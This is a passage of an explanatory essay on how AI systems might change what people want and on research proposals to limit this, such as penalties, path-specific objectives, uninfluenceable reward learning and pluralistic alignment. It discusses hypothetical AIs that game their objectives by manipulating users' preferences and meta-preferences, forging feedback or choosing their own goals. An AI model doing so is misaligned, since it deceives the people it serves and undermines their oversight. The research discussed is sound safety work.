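The best choice is d = 4μ/(1 + μ). If μ is 1, d is 2 and the tastes settle at 2, 4 and 6. Happiness is then 52 and the penalty 8, for a score of 44. If μ is 9, the tastes settle at 0.4, 4 and 7.6. No finite μ keeps the tastes where they started, because for a small enough move the squared penalty is less than the gain in happiness. An unsquared penalty of at least 8 points per unit moved would keep the AI from moving them at all.

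These penalties stop the street from becoming uniform, but they measure change from a fixed starting point, so they have the same problem as initial reward. If the neighbours changed their own minds, the AI would gain by changing them back. In thirty years it might still be trying to restore tastes that nobody had held for decades, and it would have no starting point for people born since.

One alternative is to reset the baseline each year and penalise the AI only for changes since the previous year. The table compares the two methods with μ = 1, for an AI that plans one year at a time.

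| Year | Baseline fixed at the start | Baseline reset each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 0, 4, 8 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 6 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 3.5, 4, 4.5 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 6 | 3.75, 4, 4.25 |

With resetting, the gap between the quietest and loudest taste halves every year, and after ten years it is less than 0.01. The AI never makes a change that looks large compared with the year before, and the penalty shrinks as the neighbours converge. Planning further ahead speeds up the convergence, because the AI then also counts the benefit of each move in later years. With no limit on its planning, the AI would leave only about 38% of the previous year's gap each year, rather than half.

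Carroll and colleagues examine a version of initial reward in which the AI makes a new plan at every step and treats the person's current wants as the initial ones. This lets Derek give up poetry once he hates it. But if Bob comes to believe conspiracy theories, the AI keeps showing him conspiracy material because he now wants it. Systems that keep learning from recent behaviour reset their baseline in a similar way.

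### An AI that doesn't know what people want

In *Human Compatible*, Russell proposes that we stop giving the AI a finished objective. Under his three principles, the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Researchers model this as an assistance game, in which a person and a robot both try to maximise the person's payoff but, in the basic version, only the person knows what it is.

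Uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask. Suppose it estimates that a neighbour has a 60% chance of gaining 10 points from louder music and a 40% chance of losing 10. Turning the music up at once has an expected value of 2, while asking first and acting only on a yes has an expected value of 6. For the same reason, a robot that is unsure of someone's preferences has no incentive to stop them from switching it off. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* adds that such a robot will generally avoid disturbing things whose value it doesn't know. This is an improvement on the machine that rewires everyone to enjoy lying on the ground, which treats its goal as certain.

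In the basic game, the robot also gains nothing by changing the person's mind, because the payoff never changes. If the neighbour dislikes loud music, talking them into saying yes only gives the robot bad information. But this holds only because the game leaves out preference change. If the robot can change what the neighbour really likes and is scored on the new taste, persuading guarantees it 10 points, compared with 6 for asking. Uncertainty then gives the robot another reason to persuade, because it no longer has to guess tastes it has shaped.

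Someone must therefore still decide whether the robot should learn and serve the neighbour's old taste, the new one or some combination. More knowledge would not settle this. Carroll and colleagues assume throughout that the AI already knows every set of wants a person could have and how each action would change them, and all eight objectives still have faults. Russell's method helps an AI discover what people want, while the eight objectives concern what it should do when the same person wants different things at different times, which Russell himself lists as an unsolved philosophical problem.

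Russell offers a partial answer. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of his book, the AI should consider people's preferences about whole future lives, as if they could watch each life as a film and choose one. This would help natural Bob, who could reject the film in which he becomes a believer. But Derek would choose the film about the poet, and ten years later he would choose another, so the answer still depends on when the AI asks. The reader also worries that the AI would make preferences easier to satisfy. In this summary, Russell replies that the AI should optimise the preferences themselves instead of a stand-in for them. The reader could not see how this would work, and it doesn't help if the preferences have changed.

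Russell is more confident about variety. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* quotes Russell's reply to the suggestion that alignment means giving machines a single set of values. Russell says that machines could learn billions of separate models, one for each person, and that an AI maximising the sum of everyone's utilities "necessarily implements exactly the plurality of values" that his critic wanted to protect. Such an AI would respect communitarian preferences when its actions affected communitarians, and individualist preferences when they affected individualists. It would have to make trade-offs when an action affected both groups.

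This is right as long as people's preferences stay fixed. But the AI on the street already knows exactly what each neighbour wants, and it can avoid the trade-off by changing their preferences so that they agree. A sum of utilities reflects the different values people have at the time, but it gives the AI no reason to preserve those differences.

### Preferences about preferences

People themselves may be able to supply the missing information. When Alice asked her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, she told it how to treat her future wants. Her request expressed a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have or how they may change. Meta-preferences could also distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Natural Bob presumably doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, while tired Diana may wish she were someone who exercised, even as she resents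 the nudge. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can represent such wishes only indirectly, and suggest letting people score the changes in their own preferences.

An AI can change meta-preferences too. Suppose each outer neighbour objects to having their taste altered, and the objection takes 50 points off the total for as long as it lasts. Moving both of them to 4 would add only 32. But if the AI first persuades them not to mind changing, it can gain the 32 points without losing any to objections. Designers could add a preference against changing meta-preferences, but the AI might change that as well, and the same goes for any higher-level preference they add. This is how Zinke's preference adjustment machine gets around Ann's wish for non-interference.

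The economist David George argued in 2001 that the regress is less serious than it looks. As Carroll and colleagues summarise him, most changes affect only ordinary preferences, and even when meta-preferences change too, we can still use them to judge the result as long as the two don't change together. This is plausible for a smoker who has wanted to quit for twenty years, but less reassuring when an AI discusses someone's habits and ideals with them every day, since it could easily shift both in the same direction.

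Designers could stop the regress by fixing everyone's meta-preferences at the start, but that would apply initial reward one level up. In a discussion of the forum post *a theory of human values*, one participant objects for the same reason to a scheme by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, which uses each person's own meta-preferences to work out what they want. The participant fears that the scheme would lock in people's values before anyone understood how to settle philosophical questions, and would worry less if it used the meta-preferences of someone like the philosopher William MacAskill. People's ideas about how they should change can be as mistaken as their other ideas, and people may need time to improve them.

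Kanwal and Tran use meta-preferences as limits on what the AI may do while it tries to improve well-being. This is better than adding them to the score, because the AI can't outweigh a limit with enough happiness elsewhere. One of their limits, reflective endorsement, requires that

dissatisfaction with the whole course of events, as judged at the end ≤ a set tolerance

The person judging has the preferences the AI's influence left them with. Believing Bob would be satisfied, and so would three neighbours who had all come to want 4. This limit would rule out an AI that left people full of regret, but not one that successfully changed their preferences.

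Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit called inner coherence, which restricts conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values. Alice's craving for burgers conflicts with her concern for her health. The assistant could reduce the conflict by helping her resist the burgers or by persuading her to stop caring about her health. Kanwal and Tran would prefer to bring her short-term choices into line with her deeper commitments, but some of the measures of conflict they suggest are symmetrical, so either change would satisfy the limit. Their other limits, which include a bound on manipulation, would have to prevent the assistant from persuading her.

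Even meta-preferences that the AI has never influenced might not keep people different. Suppose each of the three neighbours has long wished to be less fussy about noise and would welcome help. The AI could move the outer two to 4 with their full consent both before and after the change. Their meta-preferences concern only their own tastes, not how varied the street should be.

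## Limits on how far an AI may change what people want

Designers can also keep the happiness target but restrict how the AI may make people happier. They could train the AI so that it gains nothing by changing what people want, or they could limit how much it may change their wants. Either way, they need some idea of how people's wants would have developed without the AI's influence. Researchers have proposed several such restrictions since 2020, but have studied them only in simulations or in theory.

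### Forecasting how a recommender will change its users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argued that a company should forecast how a new recommender would change its users before releasing it. Three of the four researchers later worked on the Dynamic Reward MDP, the model used in the Alice and Bob examples.

A recommender shows each user a list of items, and the user picks one. The company can record the lists and the picks, but it can't see anyone's preferences. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to estimate a user's next preferences from that user's history. To connect preferences with behaviour, they assumed that

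probability of picking an item ∝ its share of the list × exp(β × its value to the user)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". When β is large, people nearly always pick what they value most, and when β is zero, their preferences make no difference. Training adjusts the network until its estimated preferences, put through this formula, predict the picks that users really made. The researchers can then simulate a recommender that nobody has released yet. They draw a list from it, simulate the user's pick, add both to the history and repeat.

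Someone must also decide which changes are acceptable. The researchers chose two "safe shifts". In one, preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they change as they would if the user saw randomly chosen items. Ideally, the comparison would be with a person who could see and consider everything on offer. No such person exists, but random lists at least stop the recommender from choosing what people see. The distance from a safe shift is

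distance = sum over all steps of (value of the picked item to the user now − its value to the user after the safe shift)

Suppose a user picks a political rant and values it at 0.9, but would have valued it at only 0.1 after seeing random items. That pick adds 0.8 to the distance. To penalise distance, the researchers trained the recommender on the sum of each picked item's values under three sets of preferences: the user's current ones, their initial ones, and those they would have developed after seeing random items.

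They tested this on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. Each preference was a direction on a circle, and all the users began near 130°. Users whose preferences pointed towards 270° made much more predictable choices, so a recommender could gain engagement by moving people there. They trained the network on 7,500 histories of ten steps each. The table compares a myopic recommender with one that used reinforcement learning to plan ahead. Each score is a total for one history, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories.

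| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement, but its users ended up picking items worth almost nothing by their original preferences. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues describe that loss as slight, though a company that sells advertising might not accept it.

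These figures assume full knowledge of how the simulated users change, but a company would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers used the network's simulation to train the recommenders that plan ahead, the penalised one scored 15.52 by the users' true preferences and the unpenalised one scored 3.36. The network's estimates were in the right order, but the estimate for the unpenalised one was 7.17. A company that released any recommender with an estimated score above 5 would have released the unpenalised one.

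The unpenalised recommender that planned ahead also drove its users' preferences to one region of the circle. This resembles homogenisation, but the users started with similar preferences, so the experiment doesn't show that such a recommender would make people with different tastes more alike. The penalty doesn't measure variety across users, because it compares each user's shifts only with that user's own safe shifts.

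This is an early result. The researchers chose a setting where a recommender could do better by changing its users, and they acknowledge that real people's preferences change in more complicated ways. "Preferences" here means whatever explains a user's next choice, which may not be what that person wants from life. Because nobody can list every harmless change, the penalty would also make a recommender less likely to introduce someone to a kind of music they would come to love.

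Later work has examined the idea more than tested it, and none of the works discussed here tried the 2022 method on real users. The 2024 paper on the Dynamic Reward MDP includes the two safe shifts as the initial and natural shifts rewards, both of which push Derek into poetry. Kanwal and Tran turn the penalty into a fixed limit, and Tomašev and colleagues extend the study of changing preferences from single users to populations.

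### Removing the gain from changing people

An AI may still change people despite a penalty if it gains enough by doing so. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the gain. Their method is for things they call delicate, meaning that it is hard to say what state they should be in and easy to do harm by influencing them deliberately. A person's political beliefs might be an example. The AI scores each action as follows:

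score = total reward if the AI takes the action, but people's preferences develop as they would have under a default action

The AI therefore counts what an action achieves directly and ignores anything it achieves by changing people's preferences. To set the default preferences, designers can simulate a policy they trust, use a rule for how preferences usually develop, or assume that preferences stay as they are now.

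The researchers first tried this in a toy world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path brings a reward of 1 and the short path brings 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective scores the short path as if the person were still there, so it has no incentive to push them and takes the long path for a reward of 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

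With a path-specific objective, the AI calculates its score as if persuasion left people's tastes, and therefore their votes, unchanged. On the street with shared music, this removes the reward for moving the neighbours' tastes together. It also removes the reward for talking them back into their old tastes before a vote, which was the problem with initial reward.

But an AI can change people without having any incentive to. The researchers also used a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article, in which users grow more interested in whatever they see. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15% to the training time. It did not stop the drift, and even completely random recommendations caused some.

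This kind of side effect could lead everyone on the street to want nearly the same volume. Suppose that each year the neighbours' ideal levels move a quarter of the way towards the volume they hear, and that the AI treats their current tastes as fixed when it chooses the volume. It would choose 4 every year, because that suits their current tastes best. After ten years, the lowest and highest ideal levels would be less than half a unit apart, even though the AI never gained anything by bringing them together.

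Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if preferences are stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them are unlikely to do harm. Stability is hard to prove, though one bad case can disprove it. The designers also need a causal model of how the AI's actions affect preferences and how preferences affect everything else. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't supply the quantities the method needs, so designers have to add assumptions or use a simulator.

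### Stopping the AI from choosing its own goal

An AI that learns its goal from people can gain by influencing what they tell it. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who will ask a parent which career to pursue and adopt the first answer. The mother would say banker and the father doctor. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, so the child asks the mother, which amounts to choosing a goal while appearing to learn one. The child would do so even if asking her took one point off the reward for either career, since 9 is still more than 1.

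The researchers call a learning process uninfluenceable if facts outside the AI's control settle the goal. In symbols,

P(goal | history) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | history)

where the sum covers every way the world might be, and the history is everything the AI has done and observed. The AI's actions can help it find out which world it is in, but they can't change which goal belongs to that world. If the child knew that the parents agreed, asking either of them would meet this condition.

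Preventing the AI from shifting the odds between goals isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays chess as white or black, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can choose to reverse the goal, so that it has to make its opponent win. The goal is still equally likely to be a white victory or a black victory. But the AI will choose the reversal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

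The proposed fix is to base the goal on what would have happened without the AI. An AI told to maximise whatever people write in an envelope in an hour's time can write the message itself. If its goal is instead what people would have written had they never switched it on, it gains nothing by forging the message.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a grid of twelve squares, with money on one side and a stethoscope on the other. In one test, both parents would have answered "doctor" if asked. The ordinary robot learned not to ask them, stayed undecided between the two careers, and took the money. This scored 4.9 by its own mixed goal but −0.1 by the correct one. The repaired robot went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

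A happiness maximiser built this way would serve the wants its users would have had if nobody had switched it on, so it would gain nothing just by making users easier to please. It could still gain by changing their wants for another reason, such as to win a vote, unless the designers also removed that incentive.

The designers would have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking someone what they want. The researchers warn that if people can revise the learning process while the AI is running, the AI can almost certainly steer that process. This trade-off is awkward because people would presumably want to be able to correct mistakes in a system that pursues everyone's happiness. The goal could also become out of date. After thirty years, it would depend on what people would have wanted in a world that had by then been on a different course for three decades.

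### Weakening an assistant's hold on its user

Tomašev and colleagues propose a way for a personal assistant to avoid holding people to the past. They suggest weakening the assistant's pull, α, when the user is far from the values that work best in current conditions:

change in α = κ × (normal α − α) − η × α × distance²

Here η sets how quickly the pull weakens, and κ how quickly it recovers. If the distance stays the same, α settles at

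α = normal α ÷ (1 + (η/κ) × distance²)

For example, if the normal strength is 0.8 and η equals κ, α falls to 0.4 at a distance of 1 and to 0.16 at a distance of 2.

The researchers simulated a sudden change in conditions. An assistant with a constant strength of 0.8 trapped its user in outdated values, while one that followed the rule let the user adapt. But the second assistant's record of its user's values stayed near the old ones, so the assistant began to pull the user back once its strength recovered. The researchers corrected this by making the assistant update its record faster as well. They acknowledge that rapid adjustments could make values swing back and forth.

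The rule has mixed effects on variety. It would make assistants less able to slow convergence between people who influence each other, because an assistant's pull on a person would weaken as that person moved away from their optimum. But it would also weaken the pull of values that developers give to every assistant. Under the earlier assumptions, that pull brought two isolated people from +1 and −1 to +1/2 and −1/2. With the rule, they would settle at about +0.67 and −0.67 if η were ten times κ and the assistants updated their records at the usual rate.

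A real assistant could not observe how far its user's values were from the best ones for current conditions. It would have to rely on indirect evidence, perhaps signs that the user was struggling, which could have other causes. It would also have to assume that the conditions were worth adapting to.

### Capping the change

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit called bounded influence, which applies whether or not the AI has an incentive to change people. They give the example of a recommender that favours short, fast and stimulating content, which may shorten people's attention spans over time. Designers choose a baseline policy and compare a person's expected preferences under the AI with those under the baseline. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at time t, the AI must satisfy

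Δ(t) ≤ δ at every time t

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

where δ is the cap at each step and B is the cap on the total. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far a person may be from the baseline at any time. The difference matters on the street. Suppose the neighbours would have kept their tastes at 0, 4 and 8 without the AI. The table shows how far an AI could bring them together in each case if the cap were one unit.

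| Year | Each person may move one unit a year | Running total of Δ for each outer neighbour | Each person may be one unit from the baseline | Running total of Δ for each outer neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 0 | 0, 4, 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 3 | 1, 4, 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 1, 4, 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 10 | 1, 4, 7 | 4 |

A cap on speed alone lets the street become uniform in four years. Adding a total cap of less than 10 would prevent this. But the total keeps growing for as long as a change lasts, even after the AI stops influencing anyone. A total cap of 10 would let a person stay four units from the baseline for two years, but not one unit from it for eleven. It therefore restricts lasting changes more than brief ones, which makes sense for manipulation but not for learning a language.

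Kanwal and Tran have not tested the rule. They leave the baseline, the measure of distance and both caps for others to choose. They suggest stricter requirements for systems with more influence.

### Measuring the whole street

Even under the stricter cap, the street can lose much of its variety. When the neighbours move from 0, 4 and 8 to 1, 4 and 7, the variance of their tastes falls by 44%. If they had started at 3, 4 and 5, they could all have ended up at 4 without anyone moving more than one unit. A cap on individual change guarantees that two people will stay different only if they start more than twice the cap apart.

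Applying the cap to the street's average taste would be worse, because that average stays at 4 even when everyone comes to want the same thing.

Designers would therefore need a separate limit for the group, such as requiring the variance of people's tastes to stay at or above 90% of what it would have been without the AI. In the street example, each outer neighbour could then move only about 0.2 units towards the middle. Like the bonus for spread, this limit would still let the AI swap two neighbours' tastes. A cap on individual change would prevent the swap, so the two limits work better together.

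A group limit can also be unfair. Suppose the neighbour who loves silence asks the AI for help learning to enjoy music. A shift of about 0.4 units in that neighbour's tastes would use up the whole street's allowance. If the loudest neighbour then asked for help becoming less keen on noise, the AI would have to refuse, even though the request was just as reasonable.

Kanwal and Tran recognise that people who share an environment affect each other, and that designers can't address this by considering each person separately. They don't propose a rule for groups. Such a rule would also have to cover the combined effect of several AI systems, since three assistants that each shift a person's wants by one unit could shift them by three.

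### Finding a baseline when everyone uses AI

Most of these methods compare people with what they would have been like otherwise. That comparison becomes harder as more people use AI. Suppose two companies offer assistants, and either one would move a user's ideal volume from 0 to 4. If the first company withdrew its assistant, its users would switch to the second and still end up at 4. Each company could show that its assistant made no difference, although the two assistants together had changed every user.

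The proper comparison would be with a world without such assistants, but people who avoid them would be poor evidence of what that world would be like. If the assistants shifted their users' preferences by 4 units, and non-users picked up half of that change from friends, the two groups would differ by only 2. People who refuse to use AI may also have been unusual to begin with.

| Method | What it compares people with | Difficulty once everyone uses AI |
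|---|---|---|
| Penalised recommender | The same people shown random items | They still use other companies' systems |
| Path-specific objective | People under a default policy | Designers may be able to study this only in a simulator |
| Uninfluenceable learning | People had this AI never been switched on | Other AIs might have influenced them instead |
| Bounded influence | People under a baseline policy | A baseline without AI would describe a way of life that no longer exists |
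| Adaptive assistant | The best values for current conditions | AI may have shaped the conditions |

The last difficulty arises in an extension of the model by Tomašev and colleagues, in which institutions respond to what people want. Assistants that hold people back then hold institutions back too. With the model's default settings and an institutional response of 0.05, conditions would change at a third of the speed they would without that response, and people would be only a third as far behind current conditions. A rule based on this gap would indicate a smaller problem, even though society as a whole had slowed down.

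Designers could use records from before AI became common, but these become less informative with age. Suppose that without AI, a person's tastes would have moved up or down at random by about one unit a year. After 25 years, an estimate of where they would have ended up would typically be off by about 5 units, so a rule that AI may move them no more than one unit from that point would mean little. People born since AI became common would have no such record. Comparing each new system with the previous one would be easier, but it would have the same weakness as the penalty that was reset each year.

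Even a perfect baseline might not protect variety. If people would have come to want the same things without AI, perhaps because they all watched the same television, an AI that kept them close to the baseline would let that happen.

### Which changes are legitimate

A limit on how far an AI may move someone's preferences treats good and bad ways of changing them alike. Suppose the limit is one unit. If an AI truthfully explained that loud music damages hearing, the neighbour who wanted volume 8 might come to prefer 4, which would break the limit. Using flattery to move the same neighbour from 8 to 7 would be allowed. The AI researcher Nora Ammann has examined what makes a change in someone's values legitimate.

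Kanwal and Tran offer a partial test, which an AI fails if it is expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that affect what a person wants. The test rules out scaring someone with a false claim about hearing loss, but not flattery that contains no false claims. Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements from the test because those are not errors of fact.

The source of the AI's incentive could be another test. Farquhar and colleagues use an account of intention in which an AI changes people intentionally if it has an incentive to do so and does. By this account, a casino that profits from making its visitors love gambling would change them intentionally, while a tutor whose pupils happen to fall in love with mathematics would not. But a school that sets out to make children more tolerant also changes them intentionally, and few people would call that illegitimate.

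Some legitimate changes may require an AI to move people far from the baseline. Kanwal and Tran mention addiction, discrimination and violence as cases in which letting people's preferences develop on their own may preserve a harm. For an educational system, they suggest that the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no intervention. Deciding which changes are improvements requires a moral judgement, because distance from the baseline doesn't show whether a change is good.

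People could still become alike through changes that each seem legitimate. An AI could tell the neighbour who loves silence that evening music helps lonely neighbours to meet, and tell the loudest neighbour about hearing damage. Both claims might be true, and both people might be glad to know them. But if the AI chose what to tell each person to bring them closer to volume 4, everyone on the street would come to want the same volume, even though the AI had told them nothing false.

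## Replacing the single aggregate target

Limits on persuasion don't change the AI's goal, and it may find ways to raise total happiness that the limits don't cover. Some researchers therefore propose replacing the single total with norms suited to each kind of AI, systems that express many viewpoints, better voting rules, objectives that stay uncertain, or a different measure of welfare.

### The argument for a total, and against it

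The main theoretical argument for adding up preferences is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that an AI and all the people it serves satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which require them to be able to rank any two outcomes. Suppose also that they agree about how likely events are, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The AI's utility must then be

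U(x) = w₁·U₁(x) + w₂·U₂(x) + … + wₙ·Uₙ(x)

where each weight w is fixed. Harsanyi thought the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would turn out to be should give each person the same probability.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the theorem's assumptions. People can't always rank their options. Suppose Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. If Taylor valued the two careers exactly equally, a slightly higher salary for cooks would make Taylor prefer cooking. If it doesn't, Taylor has no ranking of the two careers, and no pair of numbers can represent that. Comparing one person's satisfaction with another's is harder still, and the theorem doesn't determine how much weight to give each person's satisfaction. It also takes each person's utility function as given, so it offers no guidance on whether an AI may change one.

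The answers that developers collect may not measure welfare. Suppose a company asks users whether they would enjoy an AI that writes out copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their average answer is a poor guide to whether the AI should write out the stories, even if it is a fair guide to how much users would enjoy them. Likewise, if most raters fail to notice an antisemitic trope, an AI trained on their average rating will learn to treat the trope as harmless. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving copyright holders a veto in the first case and giving more weight to the people the AI could harm in the second.

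Their practical objection is that no single system could infer everyone's preferences, coordinate production to satisfy them and plan for an uncertain future. Computer scientists have shown that planning problems of this kind range from extremely slow to impossible to solve exactly, while markets can sometimes reach good outcomes with far less computation. This is a good argument against a central planner for humanity, but a weaker one against the AI on the street, which only has to set one volume. An AI also doesn't need a perfect plan to detect that some wants are easier to satisfy than others.

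The political objection is that nobody who could build such an AI has an incentive to make it impartial. Companies have to raise money, and governments answer to their own citizens. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect that an attempt to build an impartial planner would concentrate power and impose its creators' values on everyone else.

### Norms for each role

The proposed alternative is to align each AI with norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could accept. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should recognise that it doesn't know its user's preferences for certain, and should not pretend to know the best answer to a hard choice. It should let the user's values change through reflection, exploration or even drift, without manipulating the user, and should refuse to harm other people.

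Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already train language models to meet a standard for assistants to some extent, though they don't describe it that way. The raters who help to train a model usually judge whether a reply is helpful, truthful or harmless, rather than reporting what they want from life.

On the street with shared music, the neighbours might agree that the speakers turn off at ten and that the AI may not try to change anyone's taste unless that person asks. An AI that follows these norms isn't trying to raise total happiness, so it has no incentive to make the neighbours' tastes more alike. Its music could still change their tastes as a side effect.

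If people can't agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that designers could use norms people would hypothetically accept, and that where an AI barely affects anyone else, as with headphones, each person can have their own. Disagreement is more dangerous where one person's AI harms others, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards. They also think norms are easier to agree on than a scale for comparing everyone's preferences. This seems right for the street, since the neighbours could agree on ten o'clock without scoring how much the noise bothers each of them.

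Hypothetical agreement is less reliable when an AI can change what people want. If the AI has made all three neighbours want the music at 4, they would readily accept a norm that fixes it there. The ban on manipulation also requires distinguishing legitimate from illegitimate influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is not obvious how to do this.

### Three forms of pluralism

Other researchers want AI systems to serve people with different values without merging those values into one standard, a goal called pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. The first is named after the Overton window, a political term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable.

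Suppose 60% of a town's residents want street music to end at nine, 30% want it to end at eleven, and 10% want no limit. Someone asks an AI when the music should end.

| Form | What the AI does | Typical use | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Explains the case for all three answers | Advice on contested questions | Someone must decide which answers are reasonable |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers from the viewpoint the user selects | Adapting to a person or culture | It may reduce a group to a stereotype |
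| Distributional pluralism | Gives the three answers in about 60%, 30% and 10% of conversations | Simulating an opinion survey | Someone must choose the population, and common but harmful views appear often |

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same three forms of pluralism, and counts both cultural adaptation and personalisation as steerable. Sorensen and colleagues note that one model may be unable to satisfy every definition. In the town, a model following Overton pluralism would present the 10% view in every conversation, while one following distributional pluralism would present it in one conversation in ten.

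All three forms describe what an AI says, not how it affects its users. An Overton pluralist AI gives every resident the same survey of opinion, which might introduce some to new views and draw others towards the middle. A steerable AI that speaks from each user's viewpoint is less likely to make users' views more alike, but it could keep them from outgrowing views they would otherwise have left behind.

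Sorensen and colleagues also propose testing AI systems against a "jury", in which a separate score for each person goes into a welfare formula. One family of formulas is

w = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) ÷ n]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, this is the ordinary average, and when α is exactly 1, it is the geometric mean. As α rises, people with low scores count for more, until only the lowest score matters.

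A fairer formula would not protect variety on the street. The neighbours start with scores of 4, 20 and 4, and each scores 20 once they all want the same volume. Convergence raises the average from 9.3 to 20, the geometric mean from 6.8 to 20, and the lowest score from 4 to 20. The gain from convergence grows as the formula gives more weight to the worst-off neighbours, because their preferred volumes are furthest from the middle.

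### Whether training narrows what models express

Language models first learn to predict text by many different writers. Developers then train them on examples and people's ratings. Sorensen and colleagues suspected that this later training makes a model's answers less representative of people's opinions. They compared several models before and after the later training, using survey questions that people in different countries had answered. They measured the Jensen-Shannon distance between a model's answers and the population's, which is zero when the two match and grows as they diverge. For respondents in the United States, the distance rose from 0.43 to 0.56 with the smaller Llama 2 model and from 0.36 to 0.52 with Gemma. The models' answers also became less varied.

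Almost all the comparisons showed a change in the same direction. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where the distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44, but the researchers could not confirm what training those versions had received. All these models are now several generations old.

In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues studied which stage of training changes a model's values. They asked Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models 550 questions on eleven topics throughout training, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Most of the change came when the models learned to imitate example conversations. When a small Llama model learned from the WildChat conversations, its probability of answering neutrally about immigration rose by 0.38, and had almost peaked after 9% of this training. When the same model learned from a different dataset, Alpaca, the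 probability of a neutral answer barely changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

Training on people's preferences between replies usually changed the models' positions less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected replies tend to express nearly the same values. Some shifts were larger, such as a rise of 0.27 in supportive answers about climate change under one training method. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two replies expressed clearly different values, preference training could reshape the models' positions.

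This evidence is about a model's average position, not the range of views it can express. A model that became more neutral might explain several opinions well or refuse to discuss any of them. But the evidence suggests that developers who want to preserve variety should examine the example conversations as well as the ratings.

Evaluations should also look beyond final answers. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested whether models could follow the decision policies of different organisations. In one area of work, models made similarly accurate final decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed the intended process. Two systems can therefore appear interchangeable while applying different values.

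Training need not narrow a model's answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to offer several defensible perspectives. An earlier method combined a main model with others trained for particular communities, and needed another model to summarise their answers. These studies all measured AI systems, so they don't show whether people who use a more pluralistic model keep wanting a wider variety of things.

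### Voting instead of adding

If an AI has to give one answer to people who disagree, designers could use a better voting rule to choose that answer. Maura Rivero (2025), in *Essays in Economic Theory and AI*, argues that standard training on human preferences works like the Borda count, in which voters give more points to options they rank higher. With three possible replies, for example, each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second.

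| Ranking | People | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B, then C | 60 | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| B, then C, then A | 40 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B wins, even though 60 people rank A first. Without reply C, which nobody ranks first, A would have beaten B by 60 votes to 40.

Maura Rivero prefers a rule called maximal lotteries. It chooses a reply at random, with probabilities set so that no other reply would beat the chosen one in a head-to-head vote, on average. In this example, it always selects A. Now suppose three equal groups rank the replies A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no reply beats both of the others. The rule then selects each reply a third of the time. Maura Rivero shows that an existing family of training methods can make a language model follow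 this rule.

This would correct a real fault, but its effect on variety is mixed. The rule keeps all three replies in the second example. In the first it offers only A, even to the 40 people who dislike it, whereas the Borda winner was everyone's first or second choice. A voting rule also takes people's rankings as given, so it can't prevent an AI from changing those rankings before the next vote.

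### Living with lasting disagreement

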